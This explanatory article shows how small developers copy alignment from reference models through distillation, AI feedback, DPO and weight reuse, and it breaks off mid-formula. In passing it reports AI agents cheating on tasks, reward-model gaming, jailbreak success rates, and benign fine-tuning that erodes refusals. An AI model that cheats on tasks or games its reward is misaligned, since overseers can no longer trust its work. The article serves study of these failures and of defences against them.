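# Reference aligned models as a shared resource for smaller developers

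## What a reference aligned model is and why small developers use one

A reference aligned model is an AI model whose good behaviour other developers copy, consult or build on when they align their own. These developers are mostly small companies, university groups and public bodies that cannot afford the alignment work that a frontier laboratory such as OpenAI or Anthropic does. The laboratory usually built the model as a product, and the model became a reference only when other developers started training with it.

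### From base model to assistant

Developers build a language model in two broad stages. First, they train it on a very large body of text to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. The resulting base model can continue almost any text, but it has no consistent way of responding to requests. Given the question "How much paracetamol can a four-year-old take?", it may produce a sound answer, a forum argument, or more questions about children's medicines, because all of these follow similar questions on the web. In the second stage, post-training, developers turn the base model into an assistant that answers the question in a certain tone and declines some requests. Both stages adjust the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output.

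An aligned model is one trained to follow its developer's stated intentions and norms, including honesty and refusal of harmful requests. No model does this every time, so alignment is a matter of degree. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) forecast that GPT-5.6 Sol, then the company's flagship, would violate OpenAI's harassment policy about 8.6 times per 100,000 conversation turns. A release can also improve on one norm and get worse on another. The forecast rate of disallowed mental-health replies fell from 0.03% for the previous model to 0.02% for Sol, while the rate of disallowed sexual content rose from 0.05% to 0.07%. Two months later, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) described the next model, GPT-6 Astra, as "better aligned" than Sol, partly because it drew roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks.

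Differences between developers are much larger. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by the security start-up Gray Swan, measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. In December 2026 the share of runs with cheating ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, and open models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot were among the worst. Cheating is a different fault from giving bad medical advice, and a model could have one without the other. Still, some of the easiest models to obtain scored poorly, which should probably worry anyone choosing a model to copy.

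### What alignment costs from scratch

A team of six people might want to offer a safe health-information assistant in a regional language. They could start from an open base model with 8 billion parameters (weights), such as Apertus 8B, which comes from a publicly funded Swiss project. According to *Democratizing the Foundation for Global Sovereign AI*, a 2026 talk by Schlag, the project's co-lead, the model's training data covers more than 1,000 languages and its Apache 2.0 licence lets anyone build on it. The team's problem is all the work needed to turn the base model into a safe assistant.

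The team first needs written norms covering, for example, when the assistant should send someone to a hospital and how it should handle a question about overdoses or about a folk remedy that is harmless but useless. Such documents get long. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, is over 35,000 tokens long, according to *Claude's new constitution* (Willison, 2026). Anthropic lets anyone reuse the text for any purpose, so the team could start from it for free, but they would still need to get their model to follow it.

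The traditional way to close that gap is to pay people to compare answers and train the model towards the ones they prefer. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Nathan Lambert's textbook on post-training, puts the 2026 price of a single human preference at $1 or more, and sometimes above $10. At $1 to $10 each, 50,000 comparisons would cost between $50,000 and $500,000. According to *Lecture 8* of Lambert's post-training course, a typical contract is worth about $500,000, and the buyer throws away much of the first batches of data while the goals are still being settled. Suppliers are short of capacity and prefer well-known customers with big budgets. Before any rating starts, buyer and supplier have to agree on detailed instructions for each task, which can run to many pages. Six people who need raters with both medical knowledge and a regional language would presumably pay more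 than the usual rate, if they could find a supplier at all.

The model then needs adversarial testing, which means searching for prompts, known as jailbreaks, that get around its training. OpenAI used more than 700,000 GPU hours, measured in Nvidia A100 equivalents, to search automatically for jailbreaks that work across many requests to GPT-5.6. A health assistant with 8 billion parameters is far less dangerous, so the team could reasonably do much less testing, but it should still do some.

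Evaluation is the one continuing cost, because any change to the model can undo earlier work and because tests become less useful once models score near the top. OpenAI replaced its standard tests for disallowed content with harder ones for this second reason. It now considers HealthBench, a test of health answers little more than a year old, close to the point where differences between leading models are noise, and recommends a newer version built around the work of clinicians. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 60.5 on that version and its predecessor scored 51.8, both adjusted for length because longer answers tend to score higher. For a regional language, the team may well have to write such a test itself.

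Developers can be limited by organisational capacity as well as money. In Interconnects' *Frontier post-training recipe review with Finbarr Timbers*, a 2026 conversation between two researchers who had worked on the open model Olmo 3 at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), one recalls that the model's post-training pushed against the limits of what the institute could organise. Ai2 is a well-known research institute with a dedicated post-training team.

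### Why copying is cheap

The norms, ratings and rounds of testing used to align a model shape every answer it gives, including its reply to a worried parent, and a developer can collect those answers without repeating the work. The model that supplies answers, scores or weights is the teacher, and the model trained with them is the student. Distillation is the training of a student on a teacher's outputs. In the older technical sense, the student learns to match the probability the teacher gives to every possible next token. In everyday use, the word covers any training of a weaker model on text from a stronger one.

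*Alpaca* (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, March 2023) showed how little this could cost. The Stanford team used 175 instructions and answers written by people as examples to prompt OpenAI's text-davinci-003, which generated 52,000 new instructions with answers for less than $500. They then trained LLaMA 7B, a base model from Meta, on the results, which took three hours on eight A100 chips and cost less than $100. Five team members compared Alpaca's answers with text-davinci-003's without knowing which was which, and Alpaca won 90 comparisons to 89.

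Alpaca took 24 GPU hours, about 1/29,000 of what OpenAI's jailbreak search used. That comparison makes copying look better than it is, because the Stanford group did not attempt the same job. Their blind test covered single requests for things like emails and social media posts, so the near tie is good evidence of Alpaca's ability to follow instructions but very little evidence of its safety. They wrote that they had not designed adequate safety measures and that Alpaca was unfit for general use. They later took down the public demonstration, citing hosting costs and weak content filters. Alpaca copied the teacher's short answers but stated falsehoods more readily. For example, it named Dar es Salaam as the capital of Tanzania, which had moved its capital to Dodoma decades before. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) makes the general point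 that a student can closely imitate a teacher's answer style and still lack its competence.

Training a model on another model's outputs was a cheap demonstration in 2023 and is now ordinary practice. When OpenAI set the pattern for post-training with InstructGPT in 2022, people still wrote the example answers and ranked the model's attempts. Alpaca used a model to write the example answers, and UltraFeedback, a dataset from later in 2023, used one to do the ranking. The datasets then grew quickly, from Alpaca's roughly 10 million tokens to about 10 billion in OpenThoughts 3 (2025), a public collection for training models that reason at length before they answer. Ai2 took most of the fine-tuning data for Olmo 3, released in late 2025, from two Chinese model families, Qwen and DeepSeek. In 2026 several large developers began to train ten or more specialist models of their own and combine them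 into one. This is also called distillation, but it is different from distilling another company's model, which is common too. Interconnects' *The distillation panic* calls distillation an industry standard and says it is very likely that most start-ups and research groups of modest means have distilled to some extent from Claude, GPT or Gemini. Elon Musk answered "Partly" when asked at a trial whether his company xAI had distilled from OpenAI.

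### Answers, judgements and weights

What a developer can borrow from a teacher depends on how much of it the owner has released. A closed model runs only on its owner's service, so outsiders see just its outputs. Anybody can download the weights of an open-weight model, though the owner may keep the training data secret. The developer of a fully open model also publishes the data, the code and the recipe. Schlag lists OpenAI and Anthropic as closed developers, DeepSeek and Alibaba as open-weight ones, and Apertus and Olmo as fully open. Google and the French company Mistral appear as both closed and open-weight developers, because a company can release some models and withhold others.

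| What is borrowed | What the borrower receives | Access it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Answers | Text for the student to learn from | Sending prompts and keeping the replies; a closed model is enough |
| Judgements | A verdict on text from elsewhere: a preference, a score, a critique, or a decision to block | The same as for answers; scores for every token also need the teacher's token probabilities |
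| Weights | The model itself, to run, alter and train further | A download, so an open-weight or fully open model |

For the six-person team, borrowing answers would mean sending thousands of health questions to a strong assistant and training their 8-billion-parameter model on the replies. Song and Zheng note that a student model can learn from plain text alone, without the teacher's probabilities. Many current models generate a long chain of reasoning before they answer, but Lambert points out in *Lecture 7* that closed services have stopped returning it. A developer who wants the reasoning as well therefore needs a model with open weights. A service's terms may also prohibit customers from training on its replies.

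When a team borrows a reference model's judgements, its own model writes two answers to a question about fever, and the reference model picks the one that better fits the team's norms. Lambert estimates that this method, called AI feedback, costs less than a cent per comparison with a frontier model, so the same 50,000 comparisons would cost less than $500. An early large example was Constitutional AI, the 2022 method in which Anthropic had a model criticise and revise answers according to written principles, and then had a model choose between pairs of answers by the same kind of principle. Apertus was trained in a similar way. Schlag explains that its developers used no direct human feedback to train its behaviour, and that several strong open-weight models judged its answers against a charter the project had written. Other organisations' models therefore decided which answers met the project's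 Swiss norms.

A developer can also use another model's judgement after training, through a guard model, which is a separate model that screens prompts or answers for harmful content while the assistant is in use. Taori and colleagues filtered their Alpaca demonstration with OpenAI's moderation service, so Alpaca depended on OpenAI for both the answers it was trained on and its filter.

On-policy distillation lies between answers and judgements. The student writes the text and the teacher scores it token by token. This gives much more detailed guidance than a single verdict, but the borrower needs access to the teacher's probabilities, and both models must usually split text into tokens in the same way. Lambert gives this tokenization requirement as part of the reason the method does well within a laboratory's own model family. Our team could use it more easily with a larger Apertus model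 as the teacher than with an unrelated one.

To borrow weights, the team would set their base model aside, download an assistant that somebody else has already aligned, and train it further on health and on their language. Commercial developers do the same for other purposes. Cursor, which makes programming tools, built its coding model Composer 2.5 on the weights of Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. The trained behaviour is already in the weights, so the team wouldn't have to copy it through text. How much of that behaviour remains after the new training is an open question.

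"Reference model" also has a second, technical meaning. Some training methods keep a frozen copy of the student from before training began. Manning's *Regularization*, a textbook chapter, describes it as the strong, general model from the previous training stage. The method rewards the student for good answers but subtracts a penalty as its probabilities drift from the copy's, which keeps it from learning to produce nonsense that earns a high reward. "Starting copy" is a less confusing name for this model. It isn't chosen for its good conduct and has whatever faults the student had before training, and a team can have one whether or not it borrows from anyone else. According to Lambert's *Lecture 10*, some recent recipes, including those for GLM-5 and Kimi, don't use a starting copy.

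## Training on a reference model's answers and judgements

### Copying answers

To copy a teacher's answers, a developer chooses prompts, collects the teacher's replies, filters them and trains the student on what remains. The student practises only the situations the prompts cover. The six-person team would want ordinary questions about fevers and prescriptions, harder ones about overdoses and folk remedies, and some attempts to trick the assistant. It would also want prompts unrelated to health, because training on too many refusals can weaken other skills. In *EASE*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained Meta's Llama 3.2 3B to refuse harmful requests, and the model's accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 70.2% to 66.2%.

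Next, the team sends its prompts to the teacher. If the team has written norms, it can paste the relevant passage into each request and leave that passage out of the training example. The student learns the conduct that the norms produced and doesn't need the norms in its prompt later. Shi and colleagues sorted harmful requests into eight categories, such as self-harm and privacy, and gave the teacher each request with the safety policy for its category. The teacher wrote out its reasoning and a final answer. The student then trained on the request, the reasoning and the answer, without the policy.

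Filtering removes answers that would teach the wrong thing. For Olmo 3, Ai2 ran the teacher's code against tests and used small programs to check whether answers followed instructions that had a clear pass or fail. According to the model's paper, *Olmo 3* (2025), Ai2 also dropped examples with unclear or non-commercial licences, unfinished reasoning, heavy repetition or mentions of other AI developers. It removed training examples that overlapped with its test questions, since a model can score well on a test it has already seen. Health answers are harder to filter because no simple program can check whether advice about a feverish child is sound. The team would need a clinician to read a sample, or another model to grade everything.

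The last step is fine-tuning. The student learns to predict the teacher's answer one token at a time, by minimising this loss:

```
loss = − Σ_t log π_student(y_t | x, y_1, …, y_(t−1))
```

Here x is the prompt, y_t is the token at position t in the teacher's answer, and π_student is the probability the student gives that token, given the prompt and all the teacher's earlier tokens. The sum runs over the whole answer. If the student already gives the teacher's next token a probability of 0.9, that token adds about 0.1 to the loss. At a probability of 0.01, it adds 4.6, and the update to the weights is much larger. The formula treats the tokens in a polite opening the same way as those in a sentence telling a parent to call an ambulance, which is probably one reason students pick up a teacher's style so easily.

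Training on a teacher's answers also gives the student no practice at recovering from mistakes the teacher never makes. During training the student always continues from the teacher's text, but in use it continues from its own, so an early mistake can lead to more. *On-Policy Distillation*, an article by the AI company Thinking Machines, compares this to learning chess by watching a grandmaster, whose games rarely reach the positions a beginner gets into. The problem is worst for long texts, so it should matter less for a short answer about cough syrup than for pages of reasoning.

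### Which teachers suit a small student

The strongest available model may not be the best one for the team to copy. Shi and colleagues compared teachers for EASE, their method for making small models resist jailbreaks. They trained the same student, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, on reasoning that different teachers had written for 10,000 harmful requests, then tested each resulting student on 250 prompts from WildJailbreak, a public collection of jailbreaks. Teachers that reason at length before answering produced safer students than ordinary chat models did. Among the reasoning teachers, smaller ones worked better than larger ones. The researchers think a student with 1.5 billion parameters cannot absorb the more complex reasoning of a very large model.

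A teacher can also be too weak. A teacher with 7 billion parameters sometimes answered harmful requests, and its student did badly even after a filter had removed those answers. Shi and colleagues chose a 14-billion-parameter model as the teacher, DeepSeek-Qwen-14B-Distill, which DeepSeek had made by training a Qwen model on the output of its much larger R1 model.

This ranking of teachers is suggestive at best, because it is based on one student model and 250 prompts. If a tenth of the attacks succeed, chance alone can move the measured success rate by nearly four percentage points either way.

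EASE also includes a second round of training. A student that has learned to reason about safety does so for every request, which is slow. The 1.5-billion-parameter student used 317 tokens on everyday multiple-choice questions that had taken it 29 before. Shi and colleagues therefore collected 1,500 jailbreaks that had fooled the original student and paired them with the teacher's reasoning. They mixed these with 2,750 harmless or plainly harmful requests that had short, direct answers. After this round the student spent 31 tokens on the everyday questions and kept its reasoning mostly for suspicious requests. The share of WildJailbreak attacks that succeeded fell as follows:

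| Student | Before | Trained on refusals | Reasons about every request | EASE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 42.8% | 23.3% | 11.7% | 6.9% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 46.7% | 18.5% | 11.2% | 5.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 32.5% | 12.7% | 11.1% | 3.4% |

The improvement from plain refusals to reasoning seems reliable, because it also appears on three other sets of harmful requests. EASE's further advantage is less certain. For the two Qwen students, it was clear only on WildJailbreak, and the 1,500 hard training examples came from a separate part of that collection. On a set of jailbreaks gathered from online forums, the smaller Qwen student did slightly worse with EASE (3.5%) than when it reasoned about everything (2.2%).

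Shi and colleagues used the same guard model, Meta's Llama Guard 3, to filter the training answers and to decide whether an attack had succeeded. If Llama Guard fails to detect some kind of harm, the student could have learned it from the training data and the test would not show it. A team that copies this design should use a different judge for the final test, and preferably some human readers too.

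### Scoring the student's own text

On-policy distillation deals with the blind spot, because the student trains on its own text. The teacher computes the probability that it would have given to each token, and training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. The usual quantity to minimise is the reverse Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which at each position in the text is:

```
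KL(student ‖ teacher) = Σ_v π_student(v) · log( π_student(v) / π_teacher(v) )
```

The sum runs over every token v that could come next, and it is zero when the two models' probabilities are identical. Each term is weighted by the student's own probability, so the penalty falls mostly on tokens that the student is likely to write and the teacher is not. Answer copying does roughly the opposite, penalising the student for assigning low probability to what the teacher wrote.

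As a shortcut, developers often look only at the token the student wrote. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), a report on an Nvidia model, defines that token's score as the log of the teacher's probability for it minus the log of the student's. Suppose a parent asks about a four-year-old's fever and the student recommends aspirin, which can cause a rare but dangerous illness in children. If the student gave that word a probability of 0.3 and the teacher gives it 0.001, the score is −5.7 and training makes the word much less likely. If the student recommends paracetamol with a probability of 0.4 and the teacher gives it 0.9, the score is +0.8.

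Scoring each token also helps locate errors. Thinking Machines gives the example of a small Qwen model that failed a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan by treating it as pure arithmetic. The teacher's scores penalised the words that began the mistaken steps in its reasoning, but not the wrong final answer, which was predictable from the reasoning before it.

These methods require the teacher to score text that it didn't write. A closed service usually returns only its own text, sometimes with probabilities for a few likely tokens, and a customer can't work out from that how the teacher would score other text. In practice, the team would need an open-weight teacher that it can run itself. This isn't especially expensive, because the small student does the slow step of generating text and the teacher processes each finished text in a single pass.

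On-policy distillation can require much less compute and far fewer prompts than other training methods. Thinking Machines cites results from Qwen3's developers, who started with a student that scored 55.0% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. Reinforcement learning, in which the student tries problems and gets a reward for correct answers, raised the score to 67.6% in 17,920 GPU hours. On-policy distillation raised it to 74.4% in 1,800 GPU hours. In its own replication, Thinking Machines raised a student's score from 60% to 70% with about 77,000 prompts. It extrapolated from a trend to estimate that ordinary answer copying would need about two million prompts to reach the same score.

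These are mathematics scores, and bedside manner or refusals may not transfer at the same rate. The method gives the student feedback only on words that it sometimes writes, so a model that lacks the medical vocabulary of a regional language needs to copy answers first. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* identifies two more conditions for success: teacher and student should have compatible patterns of thinking, and the teacher must offer something that was not already in the student's training. A higher benchmark score is not enough, as teachers with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters from the same family were indistinguishable to the student.

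### Several teachers for one student

The large developers that began combining specialist models in 2026 mostly used a version of this technique called multi-teacher on-policy distillation. They had found that training one model on mathematics, programming and conversation at once made the skills interfere with each other. *MOPD* (Ma, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Chinese company Xiaomi trained its model MiMo-V2-Flash. Xiaomi first fine-tuned a base model on a broad set of examples. From that checkpoint, it trained a separate specialist for each field with reinforcement learning. The same checkpoint then answered prompts from all fields, and the matching specialist scored each answer.

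Ma and colleagues compared multi-teacher distillation with the alternatives on a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters. They scored each method on a scale where 0 is the student before the specialist training and 1 is the level of the specialists. Multi-teacher distillation scored 0.94, joint reinforcement learning on all fields 0.88, fine-tuning on the specialists' written answers 0.82, and averaging the specialists' weights 0.33. The 309-billion-parameter MiMo-V2-Flash matched or beat its teachers on five of seven benchmarks, and *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) likewise found that the student was at least as good as the strongest teacher in most domains.

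Interconnects traces the recipe from MiMo to DeepSeek V4 and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, which repeats the process in two rounds. Not every developer uses it. Microsoft also trained specialists for MAI-Thinking-1 but combined them by ordinary fine-tuning on their answers, and the Kimi K2.5 report doesn't mention the method. The details are still changing. *Do We Really Need KL Divergence for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) questions whether the standard loss is necessary and proposes letting all the teachers guide every answer.

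A small developer could use this recipe, but not to combine Claude, GPT and Gemini in one student. The necessary probabilities are missing, and Ma and colleagues found that training is stable when the teachers descend from the student's own checkpoint. The method therefore merges specialists that a developer has already trained. *M3OPD-Reasoner* (2026) demonstrates this at a modest scale, using three teachers at a time, with the teachers and student all derived from the same 9-billion-parameter model. In principle, the health team could train one specialist in medicine and another in handling dangerous requests, then merge them. Ma and colleagues tested mathematics, programming, instruction following and tool use, so it is unclear how much of the second specialist's caution the merged model would keep.

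### Copying judgements

AI feedback can cover more than two answers at a time. Suppose a user asks whether garlic in the ear will cure an infection, and the student produces four replies. The team gives the teacher all four, along with written principles such as "explain why a harmless remedy is unlikely to work, without mocking it" and "say which symptoms need a doctor". The teacher ranks the replies, and the team keeps the best one as the "chosen" answer and a worse one as the "rejected" answer. The team repeats this for thousands of prompts. Because the replies come from the student, the comparisons cover mistakes it actually makes.

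The candidates can also come from other models. Ai2's Tülu 3, an open post-training recipe from 2024, used a mixture. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) explains that Ai2 started with 271,000 prompts, collected answers from strong models and had OpenAI's GPT-4o score them.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) turns such pairs into training. The loss for one pair is:

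```
loss = − log σ( β · [ log( π_student(y_w | x) / π_start(y_w | x) )
                    − log( π_student(y_l | x) / π_start(y_l | x) ) ] )
```

- x is the prompt, y_w is the chosen answer (the winner) and y_l is the rejected answer (the loser).
- π_student(y | x) is the probability that the student, as it is now, gives to the whole answer y. It is the product of the probabilities of all its tokens.
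- π_start(y | x) is the same probability according to the starting copy, the frozen version of the student from before this training stage.
- β is a positive number that sets how strongly a shift away from the starting copy counts.
- σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1.

Before training, the student and the starting copy are identical, so both ratios are 1, both logarithms are 0 and the loss is −log 0.5, about 0.69. Suppose training raises the log-probability of the chosen answer by 10 and lowers that of the rejected answer by 10, and that β is 0.1. The expression inside σ becomes 2 and the loss falls to about 0.13. With a larger β, a smaller shift would have produced the same loss, and the student would have stayed closer to the starting copy. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference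 Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) points out that β times the logarithm of the ratio acts as a reward for the answer. The student learns which answers deserve a high reward without anyone training a separate reward model.

The starting copy matters because some answers are more probable than others for reasons unrelated to quality, such as being short. Dividing by the starting copy's probabilities makes the loss depend only on how training has changed each answer's probability. The loss can still fall when both answers become less likely, as long as the rejected answer's probability falls by a larger factor.

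In their conversation for Interconnects, Lambert and Timbers note that DPO disappeared from most leading training recipes after DeepSeek R1 in early 2025, and that developers now use preferences in reinforcement learning instead. DPO is still attractive to a small team because it runs much like ordinary fine-tuning. The team can collect all the judgements before training, so it doesn't have to keep a teacher model running.

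### Judgements stored in a model

A developer can extend a ranking to new answers by training a reward model, which reads a prompt x and an answer y and produces a single number, r(x, y). The usual loss is −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), which pushes the score of the chosen answer, y_w, above that of the rejected one, y_l. The student then generates new answers, and reinforcement learning makes the high-scoring ones more likely. OpenAI used human rankings this way to train InstructGPT. Meta used two reward models for Llama 2, one for helpfulness and one for safety, so that a developer could see when the two aims conflicted.

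Once trained, a reward model can score any number of answers without another call to the teacher. But it only approximates the teacher's judgement, and a student trained to maximize its score tends to find answers that the reward model overrates. For example, an assistant might learn that "please consult a doctor" always raises its score and add the phrase even to answers about sunburn. Thinking Machines argues that on-policy distillation avoids this problem, because a student can only get a perfect score by behaving as the teacher would. The student can still learn the teacher's mistakes, however.

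A developer can also skip the reward model and have a general model grade answers during training. This keeps the judgements up to date with the model being trained and lets the developer change the grading instructions, but the general model has to run throughout training.

Guard models provide a cruder judgement, whether a text is harmful. Besides screening live conversations, a developer can use one to clean training data and to measure how often attacks succeed, as Shi and colleagues did with Llama Guard 3. That model has 8 billion parameters, as many as the health team's whole assistant, so running it on every message would take much more computing power. It also comes with somebody else's definition of harm. A general-purpose guard might block a legitimate question about overdoses and pass a polite answer that recommends the wrong dose, so the team would need to test it on its own material.

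### Learning from the gap between two models

Developers can also avoid paying for a judge. If a larger model usually writes better answers than a smaller one, a developer can label the larger model's answer "chosen" and the smaller model's "rejected". Geng and colleagues call this delta learning, because the student model learns from the difference between the two answers. It can work even when both answers are worse than what the student model already writes.

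Geng and colleagues' simplest experiment shows why. Llama 3.2 3B put an average of 5.9 bold headings in each answer. When they fine-tuned it on answers with three headings, the average fell to 4.4, as expected from imitation. They then used DPO to train it to prefer answers with three headings to answers with two. The average rose to 81, and the model turned nearly every word into a heading. Reversing the labels brought the average down to 1.1, and pairing answers with equal numbers of headings changed almost nothing. The model had learned from the difference between the answers to add more headings, and it added far more than either example contained.

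The effect also held for more useful qualities. Geng and colleagues started with the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model from before its preference training, and trained it to prefer a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model's answers to a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model's. Its average score over eleven benchmarks rose from 57.2 to 63.4. The original Tülu 3 preference data, which came from much stronger models and a GPT-4o judge, had produced 63.0. GPT-4o agreed with the "larger is better" labels in 80.5% of cases. Geng and colleagues also proved, for a simple linear classifier, that the difference between two poor teachers usually points in the right direction, because their errors rarely align with the student's in high-dimensional problems.

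The two answers need to differ in quality by at least about half a point on a five-point scale, and widening the gap further brought no extra benefit. The student ended up worse than it started when both answers came from Qwen models far stronger than it, one with 72 billion parameters and the other with 32 or 14 billion. Both the preferred and the rejected answers had become less likely during training, which the DPO loss allows, and the student was probably unlearning good behaviour.

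For alignment, the obvious weakness of this method is that it uses model size as a proxy for skill. The eleven benchmarks mostly test knowledge, reasoning, programming and instruction following, and a bigger model is not necessarily better at judging when to send someone to a hospital. The student also learns from any other difference between the two models, including, as Blank and colleagues found, a tendency to give in to users who are wrong. The health team could try to create the difference it wants by taking answers from the same open model with and without the team's norms in its prompt, which would cost almost nothing to test.

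### Olmo 3 and its Dolci data

Most developers don't say which models supplied their training data. Ai2 published both the data and the list of suppliers for Olmo 3, under the name Dolci, so readers can see how much one respected open model relied on other models. Olmo 3 has two main versions: Think, which reasons before answering, and Instruct, which answers directly. Each went through fine-tuning on example answers, DPO on preference pairs, and reinforcement learning.

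| Part of Dolci | Approximate size | Who supplied the answers or judgements |
|---|---|---|
| Example answers, Think | 2.3 million | QwQ-32B, a Qwen reasoning model, for most mathematics, code and precise instructions; DeepSeek R1 for chat and safety. GPT-4.1 wrote tests for the code |
| Preference pairs, Think | 200,000 | Qwen3 32B chosen over Qwen3 0.6B |
| Example answers, Instruct | 2.2 million | GPT-4.1 in place of older GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 answers; several GPT models for the use of tools; various open datasets |
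| Preference pairs, Instruct | 260,000 | Nearly half Qwen3 32B over Qwen3 0.6B; nearly half from a pool of 23 open models, with GPT-4.1 as judge; 10,000 longer conversations |
| Prompts for reinforcement learning | 105,000 (Think), 172,000 (Instruct) | Programs checked mathematics, code and precise instructions; Qwen3 32B graded general chat |

About 90,000 of the Think examples, or 4%, came from three collections of safety prompts. DeepSeek R1 generated the answers, so Olmo 3 Think's first training in handling dangerous requests came from R1. Ai2 filtered the teacher models' output, removing, among other things, reasoning that contained many Chinese characters or reflected Chinese political values.

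Delta learning let Ai2 build preference pairs without a large pool of reasoning answers to compare, which didn't exist because few open models reveal their reasoning. Ai2's student, an early Think model with 7 billion parameters, had also already learned what it could from imitation. Fine-tuning it on Qwen3 32B's answers lowered its benchmark average from 70.3 to 64.5, although Qwen3 32B itself averaged 83.2. When Ai2 instead used the same answers as the chosen half of DPO pairs, with Qwen3 0.6B supplying the rejected half, the average rose to 72.9.

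Ai2 found something similar with the GPT-judged pairs for Instruct. It first tried to improve its older recipe with a better judge and better models, but the results stayed the same or got worse. It suspected that all the answers were now good, so the pairs had too little contrast. It then made sure that the candidates always included answers from weak models and used the worst answer as the rejected one, which worked. Ai2 also had to correct for length. Judges favor long answers, and in pairs built from large and small models, the preferred answer tends to be longer because large models write more. For chat, Ai2 kept only pairs whose answers differed by at most 100 tokens. This lowered some scores, but Ai2's own testers almost always preferred the shorter replies.

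Other researchers can now reuse these judgements without paying for them. *WildTrace* (2026), a study of how to detect which texts a model has trained on, repeated the Instruct DPO stage on eight GPUs. People can also search open data for faults. Ai2 (2026) reports that the interpretability company Goodfire traced part of a drop in Olmo's refusals to individual pairs in which the chosen answer complied with a harmful request. A developer that copies from a closed service can inspect the answers it collects in the same way, but it can't see the training that led the teacher model to write them.

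### What copying would cost the six-person team

Suppose the team collects answers to 50,000 prompts and each answer is 800 tokens long (roughly 600 words of English), for a total of 40 million tokens. Prices vary widely between models. At an assumed price of $10 per million output tokens, the answers would cost $400, and at $50 they would cost $2,000. The prompts add little. A teacher model that reasons before answering can add a lot, because services generally charge for the reasoning even when they hide it. With 3,000 tokens of reasoning before each answer, the totals rise to $1,900 and $9,500. They may be higher still for a regional language, since many models need more tokens to write the same sentence in it.

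At Lambert's prices, 50,000 human comparisons would cost $50,000 to $500,000. Having people write 50,000 answers would cost more, because writing an answer is much more work than choosing between two. For medical text, the cost would be far higher. If a doctor took half an hour over each answer, 50,000 answers would take 25,000 hours, or about 15 years of full-time work for one person. No small team would commission that, so the realistic alternative to copying a reference model's answers is a much smaller set of human-written ones.

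Judgements cost about as much as answers. Geng and colleagues estimate that GPT-4o's scoring of the Tülu 3 data cost about $10,000, or just under 4 cents per prompt. At that rate, 50,000 prompts would cost about $1,850. Lambert's estimate is lower, at less than a cent per comparison, presumably because GPT-4o scored several answers to each prompt. With delta learning, the team would not need a judge. It could generate both answers in each pair with small open models, and Geng and colleagues needed only about 6% of the computation that Tülu 3 used to generate its answers.

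Training is affordable too. Shi and colleagues ran all their experiments on two A100 GPUs, although their largest student had only 3 billion parameters. Ai2 spent 10% to 20% of its computing budget on evaluation while developing the 7-billion-parameter Think model, and the team should expect to spend a similar share. The team would also need a clinician who speaks the language to check some of the copied answers. Checking 1,000 answers at three minutes each would take 50 hours, and the clinician's fee could easily exceed the price of the 40 million tokens.

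## Reusing the weights of an aligned model

Reusing an aligned model's weights is difficult because the developer must either keep the model's behaviour while teaching it something new or move that behaviour into a model that lacks it.

### Fine-tuning an aligned model

The simplest approach is for the health team to download the aligned version of Apertus 8B and fine-tune it on a few thousand clinic conversations in its own language. This requires only the weights and the conversations, but it can make the model less likely to refuse harmful requests, even when all the training data is harmless.

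In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on 100 ordinary examples from the Alpaca dataset. The share of harmful requests that the model answered rose from 6.2% to 75.4%. For Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, it rose from 7.3% to 63.6%. Using the 100 examples that conflicted least with safety training reduced Llama's share only to 52.7%.

They argue that safety training leaves a model's harmful knowledge in place and teaches it to connect recognising a harmful request with refusing it. This connection depends on a few directions in the weights, mostly in the last layers, so small changes can disrupt it. General knowledge is less concentrated and is disrupted less. In the fine-tuned Llama, the internal signal for refusing still grew from layer to layer, but a stronger signal for complying overtook it. The damage was also easy to reverse. Ten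 safety examples brought harmful answers back to 0%, and 50 were enough after fine-tuning on 5,000 ordinary examples. This suggests that the model could still recognise harmful requests.

The 75.4% figure is probably close to a worst case. The same training cut Llama's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice knowledge test, from 68.6% to 55.0%. With 5,000 examples, the score fell to 28.0%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Few developers would release a model that damaged. Many small teams instead use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of additional ones. With LoRA, Llama answered 2.4% of the harmful requests after 100 examples and 44.8% after 5,000, while its MMLU score stayed at 65.3%. The LoRA result is more worrying for the health team because a model like that would pass ordinary quality checks.

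Published medical models have the same problem to varying degrees. According to *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026), the rate of unsafe responses was 59.6 percentage points higher for Llama-3.1-8B-UltraMedical than for the model it came from, but only 10.1 points higher for another medical Llama. On *JMedEthicBench* (2026), which tests medical conversations in Japanese, Qwen3-8B scored 5.60 for safety and its medical derivative scored 4.50. The drop was larger for the 32-billion-parameter pair, from 6.40 to 4.85. Aloe-Beta's developers mixed safety-focused medical instructions into its training data, and its unsafe responses fell from 59.7% to 23.9%, but it started from a base model and so had no alignment to lose.

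### Adding an alignment difference

Suppose the team has instead trained the Apertus base model on a large body of text in its language. The result knows the language but isn't an assistant. If an aligned version of the original base model exists, the team can subtract the base weights from the aligned weights and add the difference to its own model:

```
θ_new = θ_student + α (θ_aligned − θ_base)
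```

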